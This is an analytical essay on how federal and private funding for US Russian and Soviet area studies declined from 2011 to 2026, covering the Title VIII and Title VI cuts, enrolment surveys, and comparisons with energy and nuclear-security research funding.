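Gabuev was right that Congress changed "shall" to "may", but it did so earlier than he said. The *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2012* (2011), which became law on December 23, 2011 and covered fiscal 2012, provided that money from the same account "may be made available" for Title VIII, and dropped the $5 million minimum. The same section dropped a $10 million minimum for the World Food Program but kept its "shall". Congress may not have been thinking about Russia at all. Elsewhere in the section, it repealed a Title VIII reporting requirement along with more than a dozen others on unrelated subjects, which looks more like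 tidying up than a change of policy.

The 1983 Act did not protect the programme either. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to make payments; purposes* (2019), the Secretary of State still "shall make payments" for research and training, but only "out of funds made available" for the purpose. If there are no such funds, the Secretary can pay nothing and still obey the law. Matlock had hoped an endowment would avoid this weakness.

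But the new verb only allowed the cut. The State Department spent more than $3 million on Title VIII in fiscal 2012, when it was already free to spend nothing. In September 2013, the last month of the next fiscal year, officials decided to stop the funding. *Key Russia Program Axed Amid U.S. Government Cuts*, in The Moscow Times, quoted an anonymous spokesman who said that Congress was forcing down government spending and the department could not fund all its programmes. An official told the Russian news service RIA Novosti, "In this fiscal climate, it just didn't make it." Charles King's *The Decline of International Studies* (2015) opens its account of the cut with that remark.

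Gabuev gives another motive, which is that the department's leaders would not pay to study a country that had ruined the reset and was sheltering Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked American secrets. Several retired ambassadors wrote to Secretary of State John Kerry to defend the programme, but did not change the leaders' minds. If Gabuev is right, hostility to Russia was a reason to cut the study of Russia, the opposite of its effect in the Cold War. He does not attribute the claim to any official, and the budget explanation has better support, although officials acting out of resentment would probably have blamed the budget too.

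Budget pressure explains why the department had to cut something, but not why it chose to cut this funding. King pointed out in Foreign Affairs (2015) that the saving was about the cost of two Tomahawk cruise missiles, or of keeping an aircraft carrier and its escorts at sea for half a day.

Competition from other regions partly explains the cuts. Title VIII drew on the same account that Congress was using for Arab countries after the uprisings of 2011. The 2012 Act allowed up to $60 million each for investment funds in Egypt and Jordan, and up to $20 million for one in Tunisia. A few million dollars for American dissertation writers must have looked out of place beside these funds. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on the Russian security services at New York University, also blamed a "cult of 'fungibility'" among officials, who thought smart people could be retrained for whatever came up, "Syria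 today, China tomorrow". Officials who believe this have no reason to keep specialists on any one country in reserve.

The department also lost services that Title VIII had paid for, including training for embassy staff before they went to the region and short fellowships in which specialists did research for American embassies. According to Leighton, the Wilson Center, the two scholarly councils and the National Council for Eurasian and East European Research all reduced or cancelled programmes. Some activities continued for a while on money left over from earlier years. The Havighurst Center at Miami University in Ohio had a private endowment but still expected to suffer, because its researchers often held Kennan Institute fellowships, its faculty used the summer programme in Illinois, and many of its students learned languages at Indiana University.

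### The case for a clean slate

Gilbert Doctorow, who welcomed the cut in the Moscow Times, thought the field had already stagnated twice. Citing Stephen Cohen, he wrote that Soviet studies had gone stale by the mid-1980s because its scholars believed they had already answered every important question about an unchangeable state. In his view, Russian studies revived in the 1990s and then made the same mistake. Its experts followed "only one issue", the struggle of Russian democrats and human rights campaigners, and foreign policy journals no longer carried any debate about how to deal with Moscow. He put the field's contribution to understanding Russia at "close to nil", and he thought that if a generation of such experts disappeared, better ones might replace them.

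The programme's defenders mostly answered by listing its famous alumni, including Michael McFaul and the former Secretaries of State Condoleezza Rice and Madeleine Albright. This did not answer Doctorow, who named McFaul and Rice among the people he wanted to be rid of.

Galeotti had a better reply, although he was talking to a reporter about the cut and not about the column. He also thought that American policy towards Russia was neither very successful nor based on much understanding of the country, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that diplomats and desk officers move from post to post and work best with "an invisible but essential team of genuine subject-matter experts" behind them. Stephen Hanson cited a survey he and colleagues had carried out, in which policymakers ranked area studies as the most useful kind of academic research and saw little value in theoretical models.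 Hanson had held a Title VIII grant himself, so it would be good to have the same result from someone who had not.

Doctorow's own complaints also count against the cut. He regretted that Columbia and other leading schools of international affairs had dropped their language and history requirements, and he said the value of area studies had once been "factual knowledge", including languages. Title VIII paid for language courses and research in the region. Ending it took money from the work he said he missed, without affecting the opinion writing that annoyed him, which doesn't need a federal grant. Rebuilding would also be slow. Doctorow recalled that George Kennan had to go to Germany in the 1920s to train as a Soviet specialist because no American university could train him properly, and Matlock had expected any rebuilding to take about ten years.

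### How much of the field was left

After the annexation of Crimea, newspapers reported that the United States was short of Russia experts, but nobody had counted them. ASEEES used money from the Carnegie Corporation to commission *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (Gerber 2015). Theodore Gerber of the University of Wisconsin sent a questionnaire in January 2015 to 44 institutions with a federally funded centre, a graduate programme in Slavic languages or a well-known exchange with Russia. Thirty-six replied, including all those with a federally funded centre. He also surveyed individual researchers, studied four top programmes through interviews, and talked to officials and academics in Washington.

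His first finding was that graduate training and research on Russia "remain strong" in many respects. American scholars published a great deal, often travelled to Russia and used a wide range of methods. They disagreed about the field's main weaknesses and about whether it had an anti-Russian bias, which is some evidence against Doctorow's claim that the field had nothing left to argue about. The association was campaigning for more federal money, and a gloomier finding would have helped its case, so the good news is fairly credible.

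The social sciences were the exception. Gerber described them as facing "a crisis", with falling numbers of students and professors. The table shows what the 36 institutions reported. It counts doctorates from the 2009–10 academic year onwards if at least a quarter of the dissertation was about Russia.

| Discipline | Tenured or tenure-track faculty working on Russia | Current PhD students | PhDs awarded since 2009–10 |
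|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages, literature and culture | 161 | 218 | 127 |
| History | 69 | 115 | 66 |
| Political science | 50 | 57 | 35 |
| Anthropology | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Economics | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Sociology | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Geography | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The 36 leading institutions had fifty political scientists, an average of about 1.4 each, who were producing seven PhDs a year. In economics, where Atkinson had expected nearly everyone to retire during the 1990s, there was one professor for every three universities, and the 36 together had trained four new specialists in about five years.

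These counts cover a single moment, and there was no earlier survey to compare them with. Gerber's evidence for a decline in political science comes mainly from what scholars told him. Four in five social scientists said that PhD students in their discipline had become less interested in Russia, and Berkeley and Harvard, which respondents rated the two best places to train, had both lost specialists. He also points out that current students outnumbered recent PhDs by 63 percent in political science, compared with over 70 percent in history and Slavic studies, but that difference is small. The decline is probably real, since the discipline's incentives had been pushing in that direction for twenty years, but the survey could not measure how steep it was.

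The figures suggest that posts were scarcer than candidates. If a professor's career lasts about thirty years, 50 political scientists need fewer than two replacements a year, and the same universities were training seven. In Slavic studies, 161 professors need five or six replacements a year, and the departments were producing 25 PhDs. Gerber found that only one in four Slavists with a doctorate from the 2010s had a tenured or tenure-track job, compared with 62 percent of those from the 2000s. Some of the younger group would find posts later, and colleges outside the survey also hire. Even so, more fellowships would mostly have produced more applicants for the same few jobs, as a CIA analyst had warned when Congress was designing Title VIII. Gerber recommended that private donors fund new posts for Russia specialists in social science departments. He also wanted to give area-studies centres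 some influence over whom departments hired.

### What Crimea changed

Title VIII funding returned in April 2015, thirteen months after the annexation. Lynda Park (2015) told the association's members in *Title VIII Funding Returns* that the State Department was offering $1.5 million of fiscal 2014 money, less than half of the 2012 budget. Adjusted for inflation, this was less than a seventh of what Congress had provided in 1985. Park thanked the people who had lobbied for the programme, especially Dan Davidson, the president of the American Councils for International Education, who had just testified to a House subcommittee. She was relieved that the programme still existed, because scholars could now keep asking for more money.

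King also credited lobbying by universities and scholarly associations. Crimea must have made their case easier to argue, and Title VIII might not have returned without it. But the budget was still smaller than in 2012, when the government was much less worried about Moscow. King thought it "an especially odd time" to be spending less on new experts. He saw the cut as part of a broader trend, with the country "scaling back" a long-term commitment to education and research in international affairs. Yalowitz and Rojansky's figures for Title VI support this view. King also partly blamed professors, writing that all disciplines eventually "bore even themselves".

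Russia's annexation of Crimea brought no increase in Title VI funding for Russian studies. In the latest competition before Gerber's report, centres for Russia and its neighbours lost three National Resource Center grants and several FLAS programmes, and in 2015 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a further 35 percent cut to Title VI for fiscal 2016. In *The State of M.A. Russia/Eurasia Programs in the United States*, Kuchins and Mitchell complain that the Obama administration cut Title VI money for the region in the same year as the annexation. They may be reading too much intention into the cut. Title VI used uniform criteria, which had protected the Russian centres in the 1990s but gave them no advantage when Russia became dangerous again.

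Kuchins and Mitchell asked ten leading master's programmes for their records from 2010 to 2018, and eight took part. Master's students matter to the government because many go to work for it, or for think tanks, soon after graduating. Four of the programmes (Georgetown, Indiana, Wisconsin and Columbia) supplied yearly application figures. Applications were broadly stable from 2012 to 2016, then fell clearly in 2017 and 2018, when Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election was constantly in the news. After Sputnik, the number of Americans studying Russian had doubled in three years. Nothing similar seems to have happened after Russia annexed Crimea, though four master's programmes are a small sample.

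Money may be the reason. Kuchins and Mitchell found that students chose a programme mainly for its location and financial aid, and nearly every director raised concerns about student aid unprompted. Georgetown enrolled more students in its two worst years for applications than in any other year of the period, probably because the Carnegie Corporation and other private donors had given it new money for aid. Carnegie also paid for the study of master's programmes and, along with MacArthur, supported PONARS Eurasia, a network meant to bring academic research on the region to policymakers.

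Worse relations with Moscow also did the field some direct harm. At the end of the Cold War, universities had hoped that trade with Russia would create jobs for their graduates in American companies. Weak legal protection for investors had already disappointed that hope, and American sanctions after 2014 made business in Russia even riskier. Kuchins and Mitchell judged that relations were by some measures as bad as in the later Cold War, but Washington no longer gave the threat the urgent attention that had once brought federal money.

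Title VIII still existed at the end of the period. The State Department's intelligence bureau was still running the programme in 2020 (U.S. Department of State, 2020), and the U.S. Department of State's *Title VIII 2021 NOFO*, a notice of funding, invited universities and non-profit organisations to compete for that year's grants.

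## The invasion of Ukraine and the withdrawal of federal money, 2022–2026

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, college enrolments in Russian kept falling and American scholars lost most of their access to Russia. In September 2025 the US government cancelled every Title VI grant for area studies, including the grants for Russia. These events count against the idea that danger from Moscow brings money and students to the study of Russia.

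### Research without access to Russia

ASEEES had planned to repeat its 2015 survey of the field in early 2022, but the invasion delayed the work by several months and changed its main subject. Between May and September, again with Carnegie money, Gerber held 16 interviews and three online focus groups, reaching 38 people. He sent a questionnaire to university centres in October and another in December to scholars who had done research on Russia in the previous five years.

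Everyone who took part had worked on Russia, so the results do not show how university deans or specialists on Ukraine who had never studied Russia saw the field. But Gerber could now measure a decline by comparing the results with his 2015 survey, in which he had relied mostly on scholars' impressions.

The field was already shrinking before the invasion. In 2017–2022, compared with 2009–2014, fewer students interested in Russia entered doctoral programmes in the disciplines, scholars supervised fewer dissertations on Russia, and departments had fewer professors who knew the country. Graduate students took fewer courses on Russia and its language. Active researchers published less in nine of the eleven categories that Gerber counted, briefed policymakers less often, and made fewer and shorter trips to Russia. More of them were moving away from research on Russia than towards it, though some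 may have switched to neighbouring countries.

The pandemic must account for some of this, especially the missing trips. It is less likely to explain the fall in faculty numbers, which Angela Stent and others had been complaining about since at least 2014. Scholars who stayed in the field were doing fairly well. They published in their disciplines' peer-reviewed journals at the same rate as before, and won grants and worked with Russian colleagues about as often. Nearly three-quarters of active researchers had received a grant, most often from the federal government.

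The invasion of Ukraine damaged research on Russia far more than the pandemic or earlier tensions between the American and Russian governments had. When Gerber asked scholars how the war had affected such research in their discipline, 89 percent answered "very negative", many more than gave that answer for the pandemic or the earlier tensions. Research trips to Russia became, in his word, "inconceivable", and scholars could no longer collect reliable new data there. Many Russian academics fled. Some Americans ended joint projects with Russian colleagues or gave up working on Russia. Literature specialists lost less access to their material than historians and social scientists did. People just entering the field suffered most, probably because they had not yet gathered the evidence they needed to build a career.

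Gerber recommended that scholars share the data they already had, look for new ways to study Russia from outside, and support Russian academics in exile. This approach resembled that of Harvard's refugee interviews in the early 1950s, but the Air Force had paid for those, while Gerber was still appealing to donors.

Most American experts had also failed to predict the full-scale invasion, which raised doubts about how well they understood Russian politics. The government did not mention this failure when it later explained why it was cancelling grants, although a hostile funder could have used it against the experts, as Richard Pipes had used the Soviet collapse against Sovietologists in the 1990s.

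The war made Russia an urgent subject in Washington, but it did not obviously lead officials to listen more to scholars. Gerber found that the immediate demands of the war had crowded out other questions among officials and think tanks, and that the opposing camps on Russia had hardened. Some of his interviewees thought the best, and perhaps the only, way for academics to influence policy was to teach future officials.

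### Whether the field saw the region from Moscow

The invasion sharpened an older dispute over whether scholars should "de-colonize" Slavic and Eurasian studies and "de-center" Russia within them. Critics used these terms for several different complaints. They said specialists had paid too little attention to Russia's history of conquering and exploiting its neighbours, neglected the ethnic and religious minorities inside Russia, and focused on Russia at the expense of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other countries. The harshest complaint was that scholars had helped to justify Russian aggression by adopting Moscow's account of the region.

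The scholars in Gerber's survey mostly sympathised with the critics' aims. They were especially keen to see more research on non-Russian peoples within Russia, and they wanted academics from the region to get more recognition abroad. They were more guarded about money, unsurprisingly, since their own budgets were at stake. About half supported spending more on the study of other countries only if funding for the study of Russia did not fall.

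Some thought the field had been changing for years, particularly in the social sciences. The Title VIII grants of 2004–2008 partly support this view, since more of those grants went to work on other countries than to work on Russia. But the field's neglect of the Soviet nationalities before 1991 is a strong precedent for the critics' complaint. Their charge that scholars helped to excuse the invasion is much harder to judge, and a survey of Russia specialists is a poor way to test it.

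The budget was about to shrink. If it had been growing, universities could have hired specialists on Ukraine without giving up any on Russia, and many people on both sides would have been content.

### Students after the invasion

The number of students of Russian at American colleges fell from 20,353 in 2016 to 17,598 in 2021. SRAS's *Survey of Enrollments in Russian Language Classes, 2025* puts the fall at 13.1 percent, which implies a starting figure about a hundred lower. Either way, Russian fell less than the average of 16.6 percent for all languages over the same period. Chinese fell by 14.3 percent, Arabic by 27.4 percent and German by 33.6 percent.

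SRAS, a company that organises study abroad in the region, suggests that bad relations with Russia and China may have sustained interest in both languages, because the government still needs people who speak them. This is some of the better recent evidence that a threat helps the field, but it is weak, since Russian did only 3.5 percentage points better than the average language.

Enrolments in Russian continued to fall after the full-scale invasion. At the centres that answered Gerber's survey, they dropped by about 7 percent between autumn 2021 and autumn 2022, while enrolments in Ukrainian more than doubled. Students responded to the news, as they had after Sputnik, but this time more of them chose Ukrainian.

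The latest survey covers first- and second-year classes in autumn 2025. SRAS contacted 307 programmes and 226 replied. The average programme had 34.4 students, compared with 50.5 in 2018. This comparison overstates the fall, because small programmes have become more likely to answer. The 85 programmes that answered in both 2015 and 2025 shrank by an average of 38.2 percent, and the 89 that answered in both 2020 and 2025 by 30.8 percent.

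The two groups are not identical, but if their experience was similar, classes shrank by roughly 11 percent in the first five years and 31 percent in the next five, when Russia was a much more obvious danger. Even these figures leave out programmes that closed altogether. The pandemic and a wider fall in language enrolment probably explain much of the decline, but there is little sign of a surge of interest in Russia.

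Twelve programmes told SRAS in 2025 that they had closed permanently, up from five the year before, and eight more expected to close within three years. The average number of tenured and tenure-track teachers per programme had fallen from 1.76 in 2021 to 1.08, though the greater number of small programmes again exaggerates the fall. But average enrolment had barely fallen since 2024, and programmes that began with 60 or more students grew by an average of 12.2 percent.

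Interest in Ukrainian seems to have been fading by then. Twenty Ukrainian programmes reported enrolments in both 2024 and 2025. Their average growth was 69.6 percent, but almost all of it came from two tiny classes, one of which grew from one student to fifteen. The other 18 programmes shrank by an average of 13.4 percent.

### The cancellation of Title VI

In spring 2025 the Education Department closed the office that ran Title VI. It transferred the work of seven people to four others, who already had full workloads. On September 10 it sent every grantee the same letter, a *Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award* (U.S. Department of Education, 2025).

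The letter ended seven programmes, including the National Resource Centers, the FLAS fellowships, centres for international business and American research centres overseas. The department, quoting the president's budget request, wrote that the programmes "are inconsistent with Administration priorities and do not advance American interests or values". The department did not mention Russia or any other country in the letter, and it did not accuse any of the 228 grantees of poor work.

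The department gave grantees seven days to ask for reconsideration, but said in the same letter that it had already moved the money elsewhere. Eighty centres and programmes appealed anyway, Magdó reports, mostly by citing performance reports they had already filed. By the end of the month the department had rejected every appeal, again in identical letters. It gave the money to historically Black colleges and tribal institutions, according to Education Week's *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026).

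Congress had funded fiscal 2025 with a continuing resolution, which carries the previous year's spending forward, and had not specified how much each higher-education programme should receive. The department took advantage of this omission, and officials argued that it left them free to set the amounts. The State Department had gained a similar freedom over Title VIII in 2011.

Fourteen centres in this field lost about $4 million a year for Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships, enough for some 220 students, and 13 National Resource Centers lost more than $3.3 million. Ohio State University's Slavic centre lost nearly $500,000 a year, and it asked readers of the university's *Update on U.S. Department of Education Funds* (2025) for donations of any size, "even $5-10".

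The centres had been operating on less money for some time. In 2000, 15 of them shared $2.80 million, equivalent to more than $5 million at 2025 prices. Fellowship money had roughly kept pace with inflation. After three and a half years of war in Ukraine, the field's Title VI money was therefore still worth no more than in 2000, when relations with Moscow were much better.

Louis Marinelli, a graduate student in Russian studies at Indiana University, won a FLAS fellowship in May 2025. It would cover his tuition and health insurance for a year and pay him $20,000 to live on. A few weeks into the autumn term, he learned that the US Department of Education had cancelled it. The university found money for his spring costs, but he had to borrow for the autumn. Other centres combined leftover fellowship money with emergency university funds, and some students had to decide whether to come to campus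 before they knew if they would be paid.

The losses could also persist even if the grants return. Universities keep small language programmes partly because they need them to compete for Title VI money. Without that competition, an administrator has less reason to employ someone who teaches Georgian to four students. Indiana was deciding which of its languages to keep. Magdó lists Ukrainian and the languages of the Baltic countries, the Caucasus and Central Asia among those most at risk nationally. The University of Texas merged several language departments, including Slavic and Eurasian Studies.

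The University of North Carolina announced that it would close all six of its area-studies centres. It revised the decision after students, schools, prisons and foreign universities sent its leaders more than 400 pages of letters. The Slavic centre's supporters evidently had some influence, but the university had planned to close the African and Latin American centres too.

Across all regions, about 1,900 students lost fellowships worth more than $30 million, and the 14 centres in this field accounted for roughly one fellowship in nine. LASA, the association for Latin American studies, protested against the same letter. Project 2025, which conservatives wrote before the election as a plan for the next Republican president, included a promise to reform area-studies funding.

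The cancellation is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous Russia seemed to American officials, who could have sent the same letter whether they thought Russia a grave threat or no threat at all. It does show that the field got no special protection because of the danger. The department could have spared the centres for Russia and Eastern Europe during a major war there, but it treated them like the rest.

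### Voting the money and spending it

At the end of January 2026, Congress voted with support from both parties to fund Title VI again, keeping the annual budget for international and foreign-language education at $85 million. Having learned from the previous year, lawmakers also required the Education Department to keep enough staff to run the grants and to report every two weeks on how it was doing so.

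The department was due to hold a large competition for National Resource Centers and FLAS fellowships in 2026, but did not. According to NAICU's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for private colleges, the department and the State Department replaced it with a new competition for "Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need". Applications were open from June 5 to July 7.

In its *Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need (CAANN) Program* (2026), the U.S. Department of Education expected to make about 50 awards of up to $1.4 million each, spread over four years. The maximum award came to $350,000 a year, somewhat more than the roughly $250,000 that the average National Resource Center in this field had just lost. Fifty awards of that size would cost $70 million, the whole sum available, so the department apparently meant to pay for all four years out of one year's budget. A winning centre's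 funding would then not have depended on the next annual vote.

The department justified the grants by the importance of languages to "national security and economic prosperity", much as Congress had justified Title VI in 1958. But it defined the need broadly. Its 18 examples of languages included Russian, Italian, Swahili and Thai, and its regions of national need covered most of the world. Applicants could earn ten extra points for an endorsement from a governor or a state's chief education official and up to ten more for using artificial intelligence in teaching, but none for studying a rival of the United States.

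Late on Friday, September 25, five days before the money expired, the White House used a "pocket rescission" to cancel $70 million of the $85 million. A president may ask Congress to cancel spending it has approved, and may hold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In a pocket rescission, he asks in the last days of the fiscal year, so the money expires before Congress can act. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* explains the manoeuvre, which the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, considers illegal. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also called it illegal.

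The White House dismissed the programmes as "woke international education" that brought foreign students and teachers to American universities. This was a poor description of Title VI, whose fellowships went only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. It was also hard to reconcile with the June announcement by the same administration's Education Department, which had presented the new centres as a contribution to national security.

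Probably no centre received a grant from the competition. The White House budget office had withheld most of the money all year, so it never reached the Education Department, and the sum cancelled equalled the sum on offer. JNCL's *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million*, an appeal from a lobby for language teaching, warned applicants that they might get nothing. The department had still not issued its usual lists of new grants at the end of September, according to Education Week's *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants* (2026), so the results of some other competitions were also unclear. The department had held no FLAS competition.

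Congress approved the usual amount in both 2025 and 2026, but each time the administration found a way not to spend it on the centres. An endowment like the one Jack Matlock wanted in 1983 would have helped protect them, provided that the government did not control it.

The programme's future was no more secure by the autumn of 2026. The administration had twice proposed to eliminate the programme's funding and was transferring responsibility for Title VI to the State Department. It also wanted to repeal the regulations that govern the grants without replacing them. In July, the American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, joined other associations in asking the administration to withdraw the proposed repeal (ACE, 2026).

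Title VIII still existed in May 2025, when ASEEES (2025) told its members that both federal programmes were "in precarious positions". Other federal agencies had already withdrawn grants that scholars in the field held for work in the humanities, the arts and science. The association put more of its own money into dissertation grants, which was useful but could not replace a federal programme.

### The Kennan Institute and the private patrons

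The Kennan Institute had done more than any other organization to connect scholars of the region with government officials in Washington. It belonged to the Wilson Center, which lost its federal funding in 2025. By early May, in the words of ASEEES, the institute was "effectively closed".

The Kennan Institute reopened as an independent think tank after more than fifty years inside the Wilson Center. It still aims to study Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours and to bring scholars and policymakers together. Independence should make it less exposed to future decisions about the Wilson Center, but it now has to raise its own money.

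The Carnegie Corporation of New York provided some of that money on March 5, 2026, with what it called "a final grant for core support". Its grants database entry, *Kennan Institute* (2026), gives a term of 18 months, which would end in about September 2027. Core support pays for rent, salaries and other general costs, so it is usually harder to replace than money for a particular project.

The wording of one grant does not show that Carnegie is leaving the field. Carnegie may just have been helping the institute through its separation from the Wilson Center, and it could still pay for particular projects there. It praised the institute's scholarship and expected it to hold more lectures and conferences, so Carnegie does not seem to have made the decision because it thought the work had become less useful. If Carnegie did leave the field altogether, the loss would be serious, because it had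 kept spending on Russia when Ford and MacArthur cut back.

Other private money was still arriving in 2026. In June the US Russia Foundation agreed to support an undergraduate programme for a second time, from 2026 to 2028. Ohio State University's *REEES Think Tank Program* (2026) describes it as a network of professors from several universities who mentor students, particularly those from poorer communities, and help them prepare for jobs. The organisers listed reduced funding for language programmes among the problems they hoped to address. Earlier rounds had supported a little over 166 undergraduates from 44 colleges, fewer than the number of FLAS fellowships the field had lost in a single year.

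## What the record shows about fields funded for one danger

Four common explanations for the decline of Soviet and Russian studies are that the Soviet threat faded, funders changed their priorities, university disciplines stopped hiring specialists, and students lost interest. All four could be partly true, but each would have caused different changes at different times.

### Four explanations against the dates

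| Explanation | Changes it explains | Changes it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The threat faded | The foundations' turn from regions to themes in the mid-1990s; perhaps part of the fall in enrolments after 1990 | Ford's cuts from about 1967; record enrolments in 1990; rising Title VI grants in the early 1990s; the small response to Crimea; the cancelled grants of 2025 |
| Patrons changed priorities | Ford's cuts from about 1967; the foundation and federal cuts of 2009–13; the cancelled grants of 2025 | The swings in enrolments; the better survival of Russian history than of Russian politics |
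| Disciplines stopped hiring | The loss of specialists in economics and political science | Changes in grants; the sudden fall in enrolments after 1990 |
| Students lost interest | Falling enrolments in the 1970s and after 1990; some of the posts that universities did not refill | Ford's cuts; the end of Title VIII funding in 2013; the cancelled grants of 2025 |

The Soviet threat explains the start of federal programmes better than their end. Alarm about Moscow helped produce Title VI in 1958 and Title VIII in 1983. But most federal funding continued after the alarm passed, and little of what was later lost was restored when Russia became dangerous again.

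The Mellon Foundation took about three years to react to the end of the Cold War. The common account could still explain the cuts of 2011–13 as a late effect of 1991 if other funders reacted more slowly, but an explanation that allows a delay of any length would fit cuts at any later date.

The argument is stronger if a country's danger matters only relative to other dangers. The sociologist David McCourt interviewed 170 experts on Russia and China between 2018 and 2022. He found that the community of Russia specialists who shape American policy had been shrinking for two decades, unlike the China community, and that Washington treated Russia as "an afterthought" to China even after Russia annexed Crimea. But in *Understanding Paradigm Shifts in US Foreign Policy* (Russia Matters, 2025), a review of McCourt's book, Peter Rutland points out that Russia became a top priority in 2022. Competition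 from China may therefore explain why the field received so little money after Crimea, but it cannot explain what happened to Title VI in 2025.

Most of the money was lost because funders changed their priorities. This explanation can be empty, because any funder who stops paying has in some sense changed priorities. It is informative only when we know what the funder preferred instead, as we do for Ford but not for the State Department when it stopped funding Title VIII.

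The hiring explanation helps explain the field's staffing much more than its budgets. A fading threat should have hurt historians and economists about equally, yet in 2015 the leading institutions had 69 historians of Russia and only 12 economists. The shortage of young specialists in economics began before the Soviet collapse.

Student interest often moved in the opposite direction to funding. Enrolments fell in the early 1990s while Title VI grants rose. Around 2009 many colleges reported a jump in Russian enrolments, just as Ford was closing its Russian operations. Jeffrey Holdman of Indiana University asked whether Pushkin or Putin was drawing the students. Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that relatively fewer students were learning Russian because of Putin than had once learned it to understand Lenin and Brezhnev. At his own university, Brandeis, a small programme focused on literature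 and culture was growing steadily.

The four factors also reinforce one another. Low enrollment gives a department a reason not to replace a retiring specialist, and having fewer specialists weakens a university's application for federal money. Of the four, the decline in hiring probably did the most lasting damage, because specialists take much longer to replace than grants.

### How long a cut in hiring takes to show

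Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists whose careers last 30 years on average. If a constant share of them leaves each year, the field must hire about 33 people a year to stay the same size. If hiring then halves, the field shrinks towards 500 specialists, the number that half the hiring can sustain, and after t years it has 500 + 500 × e^(−t/30).

The field shrinks slowly. It still has 86 percent of its old size after 10 years and 74 percent after 22, roughly the time from the Soviet collapse to the annexation of Crimea. A funder who checked after a decade might reasonably conclude that the cut had done little harm.

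Suppose the universities restore hiring in year 22, but new specialists need seven years of training. The field keeps shrinking until year 29, when it is down to 69 percent of its old size. About one-thirtieth of the remaining gap then closes each year, so closing half the gap takes 30 × ln 2, or about 21 years. The field is back to 85 percent in year 50.

This calculation assumes that people of every age are equally likely to leave, that hiring halves all at once and later returns exactly to its old level, and that no trained candidates are waiting for jobs. Professors mostly retire at similar ages, so the table compares the constant-share model with one in which everyone stays for exactly 30 years and the field starts with equal numbers at every career stage.

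| Year | Constant share leaves | Everyone stays exactly 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% |
| 22 | 74% | 63% |
| 29 | 69% | 52% |
| 50 | 85% | 85% |
| 59 | 89% | 100% |

Fixed careers make the loss much deeper and the recovery faster. After year 30, the people retiring come from the years of low hiring, so there are few to replace. Real careers fall between the two columns, since some people leave early and many stay until retirement.

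Soviet studies was also older in 1990 than either version assumes, so a cut in hiring would have shown sooner.

The seven-year wait may be too pessimistic. In 2015 American universities were training far more specialists on Russia than they were hiring, so a department with money could have found someone immediately. But such a surplus doesn't last, because people who can't find posts take other work. Universities could also hire faster than before. If they hired at twice the old rate, the field in the constant-share model would close the whole gap about eight years after year 29. But they would have to hire four times as many people each year as during the lean period, and those people would need to have been trained already.

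### Three other fields

The US government responded to the 1973 Arab oil embargo with a large energy research programme. *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that nearly 24 percent of federal spending on energy research from 1961 to 2008 came in the seven years from 1974 to 1980. Energy's share of all federal research spending was briefly more than 10 percent, but only about 1 percent from the mid-1990s.

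In 2016 dollars, the Energy Department's research budget peaked at about $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979 and fell to about $2.0 billion a year in the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018). That 77 percent fall was much steeper than any decline in Title VI funding in the 1990s. Energy Connects' *What Peaks and Dips in US Funding of Energy R&D Mean* links the fall to the collapse of oil prices in the 1980s. The link is plausible but incomplete, because spending began to fall while oil prices were still rising, and White House budget targets drove some of the later cuts.

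High oil prices did not reliably restore funding either. Funding jumped to $13 billion in fiscal 2009 because Congress wanted to stimulate the economy. The increase did not last, even though oil was regularly above $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2014. By fiscal 2018 the budget was nearly $4.5 billion, a little over half its level four decades earlier.

Nuclear security, the work of reducing the danger from nuclear weapons and materials, lost its largest private funder while the danger was growing. The MacArthur Foundation spent $100 million on it from 2015 to 2020, then announced a final $30 million shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. A 2020 evaluation found that the foundation's grantees had reduced nuclear risk, but that the foundation had no clear path to its own goals, which included an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* indicates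 that it left for this reason, not because the danger had faded.

Estimates of the loss in funding differ. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Because the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy planned to give $10 million a year, she expected the total to fall by about $5 million after 2023, but she predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". A year later, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* put the total at about $30 million. By then, funders linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also collapsed.

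MacArthur gave ten of the field's main organisations flexible money for the transition. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of them had secured at least some replacement funding, but most still worried that they could not keep working as before. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Scoville Peace Fellowship's *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (February 2026) described organisations that were hiring little and had few young staff. A hiring cut should look like this in its early years, while the senior people are still in place.

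Some money has returned. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation and four other funders pledged up to $10.2 million through a new consortium (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). Their first call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 grants worth $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The proposals the consortium found promising totaled more than $68 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*), so it funded about 8 percent of that amount.

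Research on terrorism and militant Islam expanded after September 11, 2001. Its funding came from many agencies and is hard to add up, but Arabic enrolments give a rough idea of the boom and its end. They grew more than sixfold between 1998 and 2009, then fell by over a quarter between 2016 and 2021. Enrolments are only an indirect measure of terrorism research, since people learn Arabic for many reasons.

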